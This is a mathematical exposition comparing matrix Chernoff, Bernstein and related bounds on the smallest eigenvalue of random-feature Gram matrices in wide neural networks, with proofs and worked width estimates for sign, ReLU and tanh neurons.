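The matrix Chernoff inequality concerns independent random matrices X_1, …, X_m that are positive semidefinite, with no eigenvalue above L. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of the expected sum. Then for every ε between 0 and 1

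P( λ_min(X_1 + … + X_m) ≤ (1 − ε)μ ) ≤ N ( e^(−ε) / (1 − ε)^(1−ε) )^(μ/L) ≤ N exp(−ε²μ/(2L))

Matrix Bernstein bounds the error by the same absolute amount t in every direction, whether the sum is too large or too small. Matrix Chernoff bounds only how far the smallest eigenvalue falls below that of the expected matrix, as a fraction of the expected matrix's smallest eigenvalue, and its bound has no variance term.

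### Two widths for the same matrix

To use Bernstein, put S_j = (φ_jφ_jᵀ − K)/m. Both φ_jφ_jᵀ and K are positive semidefinite with norm at most B²N, so ‖S_j‖ ≤ B²N/m. For the variance, the square of φ_jφ_jᵀ is ‖φ_j‖²φ_jφ_jᵀ. Its expectation is at most B²N·K, in the sense that B²N·K minus the expectation is positive semidefinite, and centring subtracts K², which only helps. Hence v ≤ B²N‖K‖/m. Taking t = λ₀/2 and solving for m gives

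m ≥ 8B²N (‖K‖ + λ₀/6) log(2N/δ) / λ₀²

Tropp makes the same variance calculation for a sample covariance matrix, which is also an average of independent rank-one terms.

To use Chernoff, put X_j = φ_jφ_jᵀ. Then L = B²N and μ = mλ₀, and ε = 1/2 gives

m ≥ 8B²N log(N/δ) / λ₀

The sharper of the two Chernoff expressions lowers the 8 to about 6.5. Up to constants, the Bernstein width is larger than the Chernoff width by a factor of ‖K‖/λ₀, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of K to the smallest.

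For sign neurons and two inputs one degree apart, λ₀ is 0.0111 and ‖K‖ is 1.99. With δ = 0.01, Bernstein requires about 1.5 million neurons and Chernoff about 7,600. The true requirement is about 3,600, which we can compute because the smallest eigenvalue is twice the number of neurons that give the inputs different signs, and that number has a binomial distribution. Chernoff therefore overestimates the requirement by a factor of about two, and Bernstein by a factor of about 400.

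For larger data sets, ‖K‖ can be as large as a constant times N. The degree-0 term of the power series of K is a_0 times the all-ones matrix 11ᵀ, where a_0 is the square of the activation's mean E[σ(z)]. If u is the unit vector with all entries equal to 1/√N, this term contributes a_0N to uᵀKu and the other terms add nonnegative amounts, so ‖K‖ ≥ a_0N. For the step function a_0 is 1/4, so the Bernstein width is at least 2N² log(2N/δ)/λ₀². A much cruder argument gives almost the same width. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to each entry of (1/m)ΦΦᵀ separately, then uses the bound Ns on the norm of an N by N matrix with entries of size at most s. For the step function this gives m ≥ 2N² log(2N²/δ)/λ₀², which differs from the Bernstein width only inside the logarithm.

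Activations with mean zero, such as sign and tanh, have no degree-0 term, but their degree-1 term a_1G has a milder version of the same effect. The matrix G has trace N and rank at most d, so its largest eigenvalue is at least N/d. For the random data set from the previous section, with 10,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions and λ₀ of about 0.2 for sign neurons, ‖K‖ is at least 6.4. With δ = 0.01, the Chernoff width is 5.5 million, and the Bernstein width is more than 180 million.

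It is tempting to conclude that Bernstein loses because it bounds the error from above as well as from below. That isn't quite the reason. Suppose we first rescale the columns to ψ_j = K^(−1/2)φ_j. The expectation of ψ_jψ_jᵀ is the identity matrix, and ‖ψ_j‖² ≤ B²N/λ₀. Bernstein with t = 1/2 then shows that, in the semidefinite order, (1/m)ΦΦᵀ lies between K/2 and 3K/2, once

m ≥ (28/3) B²N log(2N/δ) / λ₀

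This is the Chernoff width with a slightly larger constant, and the bound still works in both directions. The loss in the direct use of Bernstein therefore comes from measuring the error in absolute terms. To keep the smallest eigenvalue positive, that argument requires an error below λ₀/2 in every direction, including the direction of the constant vector, where K may have an eigenvalue of order N and an error of λ₀/2 is far more precise than necessary. A modest relative error in each direction is enough, and the fluctuations of the sum in a direction u do scale with its mean there, because the mean square of (u · φ_j)² is at most B²N times its mean, uᵀKu.

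Tropp's rule of thumb is that Chernoff often gives better results where it applies. Bernstein is better for approximating a matrix in norm and for sums whose variance v is small compared with L.

### The proof they share

Both inequalities come from a matrix version of the method used to prove their scalar counterparts. For a random number Y and any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives P(Y ≥ t) ≤ e^(−st) E[e^(sY)]. If Y is a sum of independent terms Y_i, then E[e^(sY)] is the product of the expectations E[e^(sY_i)]. We bound each factor, then choose the s that minimizes the resulting bound.

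The first step carries over easily. For a random symmetric matrix Y, the number e^(sλ_max(Y)) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix exponential e^(sY). All eigenvalues of e^(sY) are positive, so the largest is at most their sum, the trace. Hence

P(λ_max(Y) ≥ t) ≤ e^(−st) E[tr e^(sY)]

and the same bound holds for P(λ_min(Y) ≤ t) if s is negative. Replacing the largest eigenvalue by a trace of N eigenvalues looks wasteful, and it is the source of the factor N in both inequalities.

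The product rule is the hard part, because e^(A+H) equals e^A e^H only if A and H commute. The Golden–Thompson inequality, tr e^(A+H) ≤ tr(e^A e^H), repairs this for two matrices, but the corresponding statement for three is false. Rudolf Ahlswede and Andreas Winter, who worked on quantum information theory, got around the obstacle in 2002 by applying Golden–Thompson repeatedly, two matrices at a time. Tropp used a deeper fact instead, Lieb's theorem of 1973. It states that for a fixed symmetric matrix H, the function A ↦ tr exp(H + log A) is concave on positive definite matrices. Concavity lets us move an expectation inside the function (Jensen's inequality), so with A = e^X

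E[tr exp(H + X)] ≤ tr exp(H + log E[e^X])

Now take the random terms one at a time. Hold all but the last fixed, put them into H, and replace the last, X_m, by the fixed matrix log E[e^(X_m)]. Then do the same with X_{m−1}, and so on. After m steps no randomness is left:

E[tr exp(s(X_1 + … + X_m))] ≤ tr exp( log E[e^(sX_1)] + … + log E[e^(sX_m)] )

For random feature matrices, the older Ahlswede–Winter argument would have been enough, because the neurons all have the same distribution and its bound then coincides with the one from Lieb's theorem. The bounds differ when the terms have different distributions, and Ahlswede–Winter's repeated use of the Golden–Thompson inequality can then weaken the exponent by a factor of the dimension.

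What remains is to bound a single term, and here the two proofs part. For Chernoff, the eigenvalues of X_j lie between 0 and L. The curve e^(sx) is convex, so on this interval it lies below the straight line through its endpoints:

e^(sx) ≤ 1 + g(s)x, with g(s) = (e^(sL) − 1)/L

The same inequality holds for matrices in the semidefinite order, so log E[e^(sX_j)] ⪯ g(s) E[X_j], where ⪯ means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite. Summing over j puts g(s) times the expected Gram matrix into the exponent. For negative s, g(s) is negative, so the largest eigenvalue of the exponent is g(s)μ, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected Gram matrix. The trace of the exponential is therefore at most N exp(g(s)μ). The best choice, s = log(1 − ε)/L, gives the stated inequality.

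For Bernstein, the terms have mean zero, so a bound in terms of the expectation would be empty and the proof has to use the second moment. For 0 < s < 3/L,

log E[e^(sS_j)] ⪯ (s²/2)/(1 − sL/3) · E[S_j²]

The exponent now contains the sum of the matrices E[S_j²]. We bound the trace using the largest eigenvalue of that sum, v, which is how ‖K‖ enters the Bernstein width. In the Chernoff proof, only the smallest eigenvalue of the expected sum appears.

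### A machine-checked Bernstein bound for tanh

Zhu's Lean formalisation of November 2026 contains the whole Bernstein argument, including a proof of Lieb's theorem, which was missing from the version of Lean's mathematical library it uses. Its numbers for a concrete case show how much the variance term matters.

In that setting training moves the weights of both layers, so each neuron contributes a matrix A with a part from the activations and a part from their derivatives:

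A_ik = σ(w · x_i) σ(w · x_k) + σ′(w · x_i) σ′(w · x_k) (x_i · x_k)

For this matrix, λ₀ denotes the smallest eigenvalue of E[A]. The neurons come in pairs with the same input weights and opposite output weights, so a layer of width m gives only m/2 independent terms. For tanh and inputs of length one, the trace of A is at most 2N, which bounds its norm. With a variance proxy v per pair, Zhu's Bernstein bound guarantees an error below t once the number of pairs reaches

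log(4N/δ) (2v + 4Nt/3) / t²

A crude choice of v is the square of the largest possible norm, (2N)², which is 1,024 for 16 inputs. The textbook inequality uses ‖E[A²]‖ instead. Zhu estimated this quantity for ten data sets drawn uniformly from the sphere in 8 dimensions, using 400,000 random weight vectors for each, and the median was 19.7. For t = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, the crude choice requires a width of about 400,000, while ‖E[A²]‖ requires about 8,900.

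The smaller proxy is classical, and Zhu claims no new mathematics for it. Lean checks that the inequality holds with either proxy, but the widths depend on sampled estimates of v. The proper variance also has to be computed with the inputs held fixed. Averaging over random inputs as well makes the off-diagonal entries of E[A²] vanish, because tanh is odd. The variance reduction then appears to be about 270-fold instead of 52-fold, but no single data set has that variance.

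But an error of 0.3 is too large to control the smallest eigenvalue. Zhu's numerical estimates of λ₀ for the ten data sets lie between 0.048 and 0.066, so a matrix within 0.3 of its mean could still be singular. The proof needs an error of about λ₀/2, which requires far larger widths for both bounds. The table gives these widths for two data set sizes. The first two rows are Zhu's figures. The Chernoff row is calculated directly from the formula with L = 2N and the same range of λ₀, and is not a published result.

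| Inequality | N = 16, d = 8 | N = 32, d = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, crude variance | 33 to 61 million | 85 to 210 million |
| Bernstein, proper variance | 0.55 to 1.4 million | 0.59 to 1.9 million |
| Chernoff | 57,000 to 79,000 | 96,000 to 153,000 |

For a typical λ₀ of 0.057 in the smaller case, Chernoff requires 8 × 32 × log(1,600)/0.057, or about 33,000 pairs, which is a width of 66,000. This is smaller than the width from Bernstein with the proper variance by a factor of roughly v/(Lλ₀), about 11 here, and the logarithms reduce it slightly further. Replacing the crude variance with the proper one does improve the Bernstein bound, but switching to Chernoff reduces the width by a further factor of roughly 6 to 18 across the cases in the table and needs no estimate of the variance.

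The concentration condition in Zhu's full convergence theorem requires a width of about 2 × 10⁸. This is larger than any entry in the first column because the proof applies Bernstein twice, to the activation part and the derivative part of A, each time with an error of λ₀/4 and the crude variance instead of the proper one. Even replacing Bernstein with Chernoff would not make the theorem practical, because the condition that keeps the weights close to their starting values requires a far larger width.

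### Unbounded activations

ReLU neurons have no bound B, because a Gaussian weight vector can be arbitrarily long. The standard remedy is truncation, which discards the rare neurons with very large activations and applies Chernoff to the others. Becchetti and colleagues do this for every positively homogeneous activation of degree q that is not a monomial. For ReLU and inputs of length one, the steps are as follows.

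For a fixed level R, we keep neuron j only if |w_j · x_i| ≤ R for all N inputs. The discarded terms φ_jφ_jᵀ are positive semidefinite, so removing them cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue, and any lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the remaining sum also holds for ΦΦᵀ. A two-sided bound would also have to limit how much the discarded neurons add.

The columns that remain satisfy ‖φ_j‖² ≤ NR². The price is a smaller average kernel K_R, which lacks the contribution of the discarded neurons. The norm of K − K_R is at most the expectation of ‖φ_j‖² restricted to the event that neuron j exceeds the level. By a union bound over the inputs and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most a constant times N²e^(−R²/4). It falls to λ₀/2 when R² = 4 log(4.9N²/λ₀), which leaves K_R with a smallest eigenvalue of at least λ₀/2. Chernoff with ε = 1/2 then loses another factor of two, and the result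 is σ_min(Φ)² ≥ mλ₀/4 with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ 52 (N/λ₀) log(4.9N²/λ₀) log(N/δ)

Truncation therefore adds one logarithm to the width. For a general degree q it adds the q-th power of a logarithm.

Becchetti and colleagues call this property stable rank lifting, since it keeps the smallest singular value away from zero by a definite amount and does not merely make the rank equal to N. With the lower bounds on λ₀ in terms of the separation angle θ, the sufficient widths are, up to constants,

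m ≥ N √(log N) log(N/δ) / θ for sign neurons

m ≥ N (log N)^(3/2) log(N/θ) log(N/δ) / θ³ for ReLU neurons

Sign neurons need no truncation, because every column has squared length exactly N. The dimension d appears in neither formula. Using the direct Bernstein bound for sign neurons instead would double the power of 1/θ.

For ReLU, these widths can be much larger than necessary. For the three inputs spaced 0.1 radians apart in the previous section, λ₀ is 7.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the truncated Chernoff bound with δ = 0.01 requires about 170 million neurons. Most of that width comes from the limit L, the largest contribution a neuron can make in any direction. In the direction that determines λ₀, a neuron contributes at most about θ²‖w‖²/6, far below the limit of NR² in the bound.

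For high powers of ReLU, some loss from rare large activations is unavoidable. Becchetti and colleagues show this with a single input of length one and the activation ReLU^q, for which ΦΦᵀ is a number, the sum of the 2q-th powers of the positive weights. Its mean comes almost entirely from a few unusually large weights. If no weight exceeds √(q/(2e)), the sum is less than a quarter of its mean, and for q ≥ 4 this happens with probability at least exp(−m e^(−q/(4e))). With q = 100 and m = 1,000 neurons, the probability is at least 90 percent. In the same example, ΦΦᵀ has full rank whenever at least one weight is positive, whatever q is.

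### The factor log N

The logarithm of N in both widths comes from the trace step in the proof and is unrelated to the power of log N in the lower bounds on λ₀. Whether the logarithm in the widths is necessary depends on how the length of the feature columns is distributed.

Tropp shows with a simple example that the logarithmic factor in the matrix Chernoff inequality is necessary. Let each column be √N times a coordinate vector chosen uniformly at random, as if every neuron responded to exactly one of the N inputs. Then K is the identity, λ₀ = 1, and ‖φ_j‖² = N. The Gram matrix is diagonal, and its smallest eigenvalue is positive exactly when every input has at least one neuron. This is the coupon-collector problem of how many random draws it takes to obtain all N kinds of coupon. After m draws, the expected number of missing kinds is about N e^(−m/N), which drops below one at m = N log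 N. Chernoff's bound on the expected smallest eigenvalue becomes positive at the same point, so the inequality is sharp here, including the constant. For 1,000 inputs, the threshold is about 6,900 neurons.

Sign neurons on N orthogonal inputs, which exist only when d ≥ N, need less width than the coupon example. The numbers w · x_i are independent Gaussians, so Φ is a matrix of independent random signs. Again K is the identity and ‖φ_j‖² = N. Chernoff uses no other information about the columns, so it gives the same width as in the coupon example. But the net argument that Rudelson used for matrices with independent entries shows that the smallest singular value of Φ is of order √m as soon as m exceeds a constant multiple of N, with no logarithmic factor.

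The two examples differ in how likely a single direction is to fail. In the coupon example, only one neuron in N contributes to the direction of input i, so the chance that it receives nothing is e^(−m/N), and covering all N directions requires m of order N log N. In the sign example, every neuron contributes exactly 1 in the direction of any single input. In an arbitrary direction u, the contribution (u · φ_j)² varies, but its fourth-moment ratio is at most 3, so the chance that the sum falls below half its mean is exponentially small in m, at a rate that does not depend on N. A union bound over a net of e^(CN) directions then requires only m proportional to N.

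Real random features can show both behaviours. One example uses sign neurons and N/2 pairs of inputs, where the inputs in each pair are separated by a small angle θ and different pairs are orthogonal. If every one of the m neurons gives both inputs in some pair the same sign, two rows of Φ are identical and the rank is below N. The expected number of such pairs is (N/2)(1 − θ/π)^m, so full rank requires m to be at least about (π/θ) log(N/2). This is a coupon-collector effect, but the logarithm multiplies 1/θ, whereas in the Chernoff width it multiplies N/θ. For 1,000 inputs and pairs one degree apart, the pairs require about 1,100 neurons, while the Chernoff formula with δ = 0.01 gives about 8 million.

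In 2014 Tropp described the search for a simple criterion for when the logarithms belong as a subject of ongoing research. The monograph also warns that both tail bounds can overestimate the probability of failure. It recommends bounding the expected eigenvalue first and then applying a scalar concentration inequality around that value. For sign neurons, the expectation bound is

E[σ_min(Φ)²] ≥ 0.63 mλ₀ − N log N

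which is positive once m exceeds about 1.6 N log N/λ₀.

### Random data as well as random weights

If the inputs are random too, the terms of the Gram matrix are no longer independent, because all neurons share the same data. The usual solution is to condition on the data, which makes the terms independent again. Chen, Schaeffer and Ward (2022), in *Concentration of Random Feature Matrices in High-Dimensions*, do this for complex exponential features, exp(i w · x), which are common in kernel approximation. The weights are Gaussian with variance τ² per coordinate. The input coordinates are independent, with mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Their variance is γ²/d, so the typical length of an input is γ in any dimension d.

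Every entry of Φ has absolute value 1, so ‖φ_j‖² = N exactly. Given the data, the average kernel is the Gaussian kernel

K_ik = exp(−τ²‖x_i − x_k‖²/2)

The proof splits the distance between the normalised Gram matrix and the identity into two parts. The distance from the Gram matrix to K depends on the random weights, and matrix Bernstein controls it. The distance from K to the identity depends only on the data. If d is at least a constant times log(N/δ), then with high probability every pair of inputs satisfies ‖x_i − x_k‖² ≥ γ²/2, so the off-diagonal entries of K are at most exp(−γ²τ²/4). By Gershgorin's theorem, K is then within η of the identity if γ²τ² ≥ 4 log(2N/η). The conclusion is that all eigenvalues of the normalised Gram matrix lie within 2η of 1, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, once

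m ≥ C η^(−2) N log(2N/δ)

for a universal constant C.

Bernstein gives nearly the same width as Chernoff here, because K is close to the identity. ‖K‖ and λ₀ are then both close to 1, and so is the factor ‖K‖/λ₀ that separates the two widths. The condition on γτ keeps K close to the identity by making the features oscillate so fast that any two inputs receive nearly unrelated values. Without that condition, the smoothness of the exponential could make λ₀ fall faster than any fixed power of the separation angle, as can happen with tanh. However, a kernel matrix close to the identity contains almost no information about the similarity between different inputs, so a good condition number does not by itself imply good predictions on new data.

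The dimension enters only through a logarithm of N. This improves on earlier work for the same features, which needed a larger product of the two variances to make the failure probability small. As in other results for random data, the failure probability includes the chance of an unlucky data set, and only a larger d reduces that chance. Chen and colleagues also prove a version for fixed inputs, which removes this dependence on the data. If every squared distance is at least r and τ² ≥ (2/r) log(N/η), the same width brings the normalised Gram matrix within η of K with probability at least 1 − δ.

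In the experiments, the matrices could be well conditioned outside the range the theorem covers. With 100 Gaussian inputs, γ = 1 and τ = 3, the product γ²τ² is 9, but the theorem requires more than 21 even at the loosest accuracy. In dimension 3, the smallest singular values were close to zero. From dimension 6 on, all singular values lay between about 0.5 and 2 with both 500 and 5,000 neurons, and they were closer together with 5,000.

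## Full rank and lower-tail methods that avoid matrix concentration

For sign neurons and 1,000 inputs in close pairs, matrix Chernoff requires about 8 million neurons, while full rank may need little more than 1,100. Matrix Chernoff uses only the average kernel K and a limit on column length, so a better bound has to use more of the structure of Φ. Most classical random matrix theory does not help directly because it assumes independent entries, whereas the N entries of one column of Φ are functions of a single d-dimensional Gaussian vector. This dependence is strong when d is much smaller than N. With sign neurons and N inputs in the plane, for example, only 2N of the 2^N possible columns occur.

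### Splitting the Gram matrix

One can handle the dependence by writing (1/m)ΦΦᵀ = D + R, where D holds the diagonal entries and R the rest. He starts from such a split for ReLU networks when the data dimension is at least the number of inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of D + R is at least the smallest diagonal entry of D minus ‖R‖. The diagonal entries of D are easy to control because each is an average of m independent squares. The entries of R all depend on the same weights, so the tightness of the bound depends on how carefully one estimates ‖R‖.

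For sign neurons, D is the identity, so the split itself loses nothing. If the N inputs are orthogonal, Φ is a matrix of independent random signs, and each off-diagonal entry is an average of m random signs, with a typical size of √(2/(πm)). Gershgorin's theorem adds up the absolute values in a row, and this sum is below 1 only if m exceeds about 2N²/π, or about 640,000 neurons for 1,000 inputs. By the Bai–Yin law, the true smallest eigenvalue is close to (1 − √(N/m))² for large N and m, which is positive for every m > N. Gershgorin's theorem requires many more neurons because adding absolute values ignores the cancellation between positive and negative entries.

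Even the exact norm of R is too pessimistic here. It is about 2√(N/m) + N/m, which is below 1 only when m > 5.8N. This norm comes from the largest eigenvalue of R, and the smallest eigenvalue is closer to zero.

The split loses more when the activation has a nonzero mean. For step neurons and N orthogonal inputs, K is (1/4)I + (1/4)11ᵀ, so λ₀ = 1/4 for every N. The diagonal entries of K are 1/2 and the off-diagonal part has norm (N − 1)/4, so the split gives no positive lower bound when N ≥ 3, even at infinite width. Subtracting the average of all m columns from each column before splitting fixes this. Centring can only lower the Gram matrix in the semidefinite order, so a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the centred Gram matrix also holds for the original.

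### Full rank, one column at a time

Proving that Φ has rank N, without asking how large its smallest singular value is, turns out to need neither K nor any bound on R. Becchetti and colleagues show that for every positively homogeneous activation of integer degree that is not a monomial, Φ has full rank with probability at least 1 − δ once

m ≥ (8π/θ) max{N, 4 log(1/δ)}

The proof adds the columns one by one. If the columns so far span a proper subspace V of the N-dimensional space, then by the key lemma a new column lies outside V with probability at least θ/(4π), whatever V is.

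To prove it, choose a nonzero vector v orthogonal to V and let u_i be the inputs rescaled to length one. The new column, with weight vector w, certainly lies outside V if

F(w) = v_1 σ(w · u_1) + … + v_N σ(w · u_N)

is not zero. Let k be the number of nonzero coefficients v_i. If k = 1, F is nonzero with probability at least 1/2, so take k ≥ 2. Each of these k inputs defines a hyperplane in the space of weights, made up of the vectors w with w · u_i = 0. The k hyperplanes cut weight space into cones, called chambers. Inside a chamber no inner product w · u_i changes sign, so F is a polynomial there. It is either zero throughout the chamber or nonzero almost everywhere in it.

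F cannot be zero throughout two chambers that share a wall. For sign neurons, crossing the wall that belongs to input i changes F by ±2v_i. For ReLU neurons, F is linear on each side, and the two linear functions differ by v_i(w · u_i). For higher powers, if F were zero on both sides, σ(w · u_i) would equal a combination of the other terms near the wall. Those terms are smooth there, so the two branches of σ would join smoothly at zero, which happens only if σ is a monomial.

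It remains to show that a random weight vector often has a neighbour exactly one wall away. Draw a second Gaussian vector h, independent of w, and set

w̃ = (w + sh)/√(1 + s²), with s = θ/k

The vector w̃ has the same standard Gaussian distribution as w and lies close to it. Each hyperplane separates them with probability arctan(s)/π, or about θ/(πk), so the expected number of hyperplanes between them is about θ/π.

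The separation angle matters because a short step can cross two hyperplanes at once. For fixed h, this happens only if w lies in a thin strip along each of them, and the strips overlap heavily when the hyperplanes are nearly parallel. If the angle between any two inputs is at least θ, the probability of crossing both hyperplanes in a given pair is at most θ/(2πk²). Subtracting the probabilities for all k(k − 1) ordered pairs from the expected number of crossings shows that the chance of exactly one crossing is at least θ/(2π).

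If exactly one wall separates w and w̃, then with probability one F is nonzero for at least one of them. Since w and w̃ have the same distribution, F(w) is nonzero with probability at least half of θ/(2π), which proves the lemma. The step size is s = θ/k because a longer step would often cross several walls and a shorter one would rarely cross any. With this choice k cancels, so neither N nor d appears in the bound.

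The width follows from a counting argument. Let p = θ/(4π). Until the rank reaches N, each new column raises it with probability at least p, whatever the earlier columns were. The matrix lacks full rank only if fewer than N of its m columns raise the rank, which has probability at most 2^N (1 − p/2)^m. When mp ≥ 2N, this is at most exp(−mp/8).

The same width works for sign, ReLU and all powers of ReLU, without truncation, because the argument does not depend on the length of the columns. For 1,000 inputs one degree apart and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 1.44 million neurons. For the three ReLU inputs spaced 0.1 radians apart, it gives about 4,600.

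### How much of this width is necessary

Full rank always requires m ≥ N. Becchetti and colleagues use two small examples to show that the dependence on θ and δ is also right. For the pair of sign inputs at angle θ, a failure probability of δ requires

m ≥ (π/(2θ)) log(1/δ)

For ReLU neurons, the argument uses the three inputs on an arc. A neuron's hyperplane misses the arc with probability 1 − 2θ/π, and its column then satisfies a fixed linear relation. The rank is therefore below three with probability at least (1 − 2θ/π)^m, and keeping that probability at most δ requires m ≥ (π/(4θ)) log(1/δ). At θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, solving (1 − 2θ/π)^m ≤ δ directly gives a stronger requirement of at least 70 neurons.

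These examples have two or three inputs, so they leave open whether a large data set can require a width proportional to N/θ. A much smaller width is enough in one case that can be solved exactly. With sign neurons and 180 inputs in the plane at 0, 1, 2, …, 179 degrees, each neuron's hyperplane is a line through the origin that falls into one of 180 equally likely gaps between inputs. The gap determines the neuron's column of Φ up to its sign. The possible columns are linearly independent, so Φ has full rank exactly when every gap contains the line of at least one neuron. This is a coupon-collector problem, and about 1,760 neurons are enough with probability 99 percent, whereas the theorem requires 259,000. The proof uses the worst escape probability, θ/(4π), at each of the N steps, but in this example the early columns nearly always raise the rank and only the last few gaps are hard to hit.

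The theorem is nevertheless a large improvement on earlier work. *Rank Lifting and Random Non-Linear Maps* (Drago, Bucarelli and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) studied the same question for sign neurons, also using the chambers that the data cut out of weight space. It bounded the escape probability through the volumes of these chambers, using new isoperimetric-type inequalities. Because a chamber can be extremely small when many hyperplanes meet, the resulting width bound in general dimension grows exponentially with N and in proportion to √d. The bound is linear in two dimensions and polynomial in three. The newer proof still compares adjacent chambers, but it uses the probability of crossing a single wall instead of the chambers' volumes.

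### From full rank to a lower bound

Full rank does not bound the size of the weights that fit the labels or the training time. The escape lemma could help with these only if F(w) were bounded away from zero, not merely nonzero. For sign neurons, F jumps by 2|v_i| across a wall, where v_i is that wall's coefficient, and v_i can be tiny.

Averaging over the walls and taking the step with k = N shows that w and w̃ differ only at wall i with probability at least θ/(2πN). Since the mean of (F(w) − F(w̃))² is at most four times the mean of F(w)², λ₀ ≥ θ/(2πN) for sign neurons. This direct calculation, which is not a published result, gives a larger lower bound than the closed power-series formula only for nine inputs or fewer.

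Koltchinskii and Mendelson (2013), in *Bounding the smallest singular value of a random matrix without concentration*, replace the event F ≠ 0 by one with a threshold. They start from a difference between the two ends of the spectrum. One very long column is enough to make the largest singular value large, so an upper bound needs control of the column lengths. A long column cannot make the smallest singular value small. For a threshold t, define

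Q(t) = the minimum of P(|u · φ| ≥ t) over all unit vectors u

where φ is one random column. In terms of Φ, their theorem concerns the random sum of columns ε_1φ_1 + … + ε_mφ_m with independent random signs ε_j. If the expected length of this sum is at most mτQ(2τ)/16 for some τ > 0, then

σ_min(Φ)² ≥ mτ²Q(2τ)/2

with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−mQ(2τ)²/8). For sign neurons the expected length is at most √(Nm), so m ≥ 256N/(τQ(2τ))² is sufficient. There is no factor log N.

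The proof bounds the average of (u · φ_j)² from below by τ² times the fraction of neurons with |u · φ_j| ≥ τ. This fraction lies between 0 and 1 however long the columns are, and changing one neuron moves it by at most 1/m, so standard inequalities for bounded quantities control it for all directions u at once. *Matrix anti-concentration inequalities with applications* (2021) credits Koltchinskii and Mendelson with observing that the Gram matrix need not concentrate for such a bound to hold.

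For activation columns, Q must not be too small at some positive threshold, but on separated data it is always fairly small. With sign neurons, a direction u that picks out one input gives |u · φ| = 1, so 2τ can be at most 1. If two inputs lie at angle θ, the direction u = (1, −1)/√2 on that pair gives u · φ = 0 except with probability θ/π, so Q(2τ) ≤ θ/π. Even in the best case, the sufficient width is therefore 1,024π²N/θ². At one degree this is 33 million neurons per input, whereas the Chernoff bound requires 720 log(N/δ) per input. The method removes the logarithm but requires more neurons at any realistic N.

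### Fourth moments

Oliveira's theorem loses less, because it compares ‖Φᵀu‖² with its own mean in each direction. Suppose that for some number h

E[(u · φ)⁴] ≤ h² (uᵀKu)² for every vector u

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every u satisfies

(1/m)‖Φᵀu‖² ≥ (1 − 7h √((N + 2 log(2/δ))/m)) uᵀKu

So m ≥ 196h²(N + 2 log(2/δ)) neurons give σ_min(Φ)² ≥ mλ₀/2, again without a log N factor. Multiplying all columns by a fixed matrix does not change the condition, so neither λ₀ nor ‖K‖ appears in the width bound.

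Fourth moments are too weak to give the upper bound on ‖Φ‖ that a net argument needs. Oliveira instead averages the sum over a small Gaussian cloud of vectors around u, with covariance I/N. A variational formula for relative entropy then turns the lower-tail bound for a single direction into a bound that holds for all clouds at once, with an extra term equal to the relative entropy between the cloud around u and the cloud around zero. For a unit vector u this term is N/2, and it replaces the logarithm of the number of net points. The averaging adds an error proportional to the trace of the Gram matrix, and truncation keeps that error small.

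For activation columns, the sufficient width depends on h², the largest ratio over u of the fourth moment of u · φ to its squared second moment. This can be computed exactly for sign neurons in the plane. The value of (u · φ)² depends only on which gap contains the neuron's line, and a suitable u makes it zero for every gap except one. The largest ratio is therefore one over the probability of the narrowest gap, so h² = π/θ. When θ is one degree, the sufficient width is about 35,000(N + 2 log(2/δ)). This width has order N/θ, which is the Chernoff order without the logarithm, but its constant is so large that Chernoff gives a smaller width as long as log(N/δ) is below 49.

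For ReLU neurons the gain can be large. In the earlier example of three inputs spaced θ apart, only neurons whose hyperplanes cross the arc contribute in the direction (1, −2 cos θ, 1). Computing both moments gives a ratio of about 9π/(5θ), or 57 at θ = 0.1, and no other direction has a noticeably larger one. Oliveira's theorem then requires about 150,000 neurons for δ = 0.01, whereas truncation and Chernoff require about 170 million and guarantee only mλ₀/4. The contributions are both rare and small, but only their rarity raises h², because their size cancels in the ratio.

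This condition is strictly harder to prove than the escape lemma. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a moment ratio of at most h² implies that u · φ is nonzero with probability at least 1/h². A bound on h² of order 1/θ would therefore imply the lemma up to a constant, but the lemma does not bound fourth moments. Such a bound probably fails in higher dimensions. If inputs with spacing θ cover the sphere in three dimensions, some combination of their activations should be concentrated on weight directions within about θ of a single line, and a random neuron has a weight in that region with probability of order θ². This argument is heuristic. There appears to be no published estimate of h² for ReLU or sign columns on general separated data. The only general bound that follows immediately is h² ≤ N/λ₀ for sign neurons, since (u · φ)² ≤ N for unit vectors u, and it makes the width quadratic in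 N.

### Comparison with a Gaussian matrix

One number h² for all directions ignores how many directions are bad. Tropp (2025), in *Comparison theorems for the minimum eigenvalue of a random positive-semidefinite matrix*, keeps this information by comparing the Gram matrix with a Gaussian one. Let Z be the symmetric Gaussian matrix with mean mK for which the variance of tr(MZ) is m E[(φᵀMφ)²] for every symmetric matrix M. Then for all t ≥ 0

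P(σ_min(Φ)² ≤ E[λ_min(Z)] − t) ≤ 2N exp(−t²/(2v))

where v is the largest variance of uᵀZu over unit vectors u, or m times the largest value of E[(u · φ)⁴].

The scalar version of this statement is elementary. If Y is a sum of m independent copies of a nonnegative number W, then for every s ≥ 0, E[e^(−sY)] is at most its value for a Gaussian with mean mE[W] and variance mE[W²]. Tropp extends this to matrices using Stahl's theorem, which states that for symmetric A and H, the function t ↦ tr exp(A + tH) is a sum or integral of exponentials e^(λt) with nonnegative weights. The dimension N still enters through the trace, but log N now multiplies only v, which measures the fluctuation in a single direction. The fluctuation of the whole matrix enters through E[λ_min(Z)], which can be estimated with a better tool than a union bound.

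For N orthogonal inputs and sign neurons, the comparison gives

E[σ_min(Φ)²] ≥ m − 2√(Nm) − √(6m log(2N))

With 1,000 inputs, this is positive from about 4,900 neurons on. To guarantee σ_min(Φ)² ≥ m/2 with 99 percent probability, the theorem requires about 20,600 neurons and the Chernoff bound about 92,000. According to the Bai–Yin law, the true threshold is near 11,700. If instead each neuron responds to exactly one input, as in the coupon-collector example, Z is a diagonal matrix with N independent Gaussian entries. The smallest entry is about √(2mN log N) below the mean, so the bound again includes the log N factor that this example requires.

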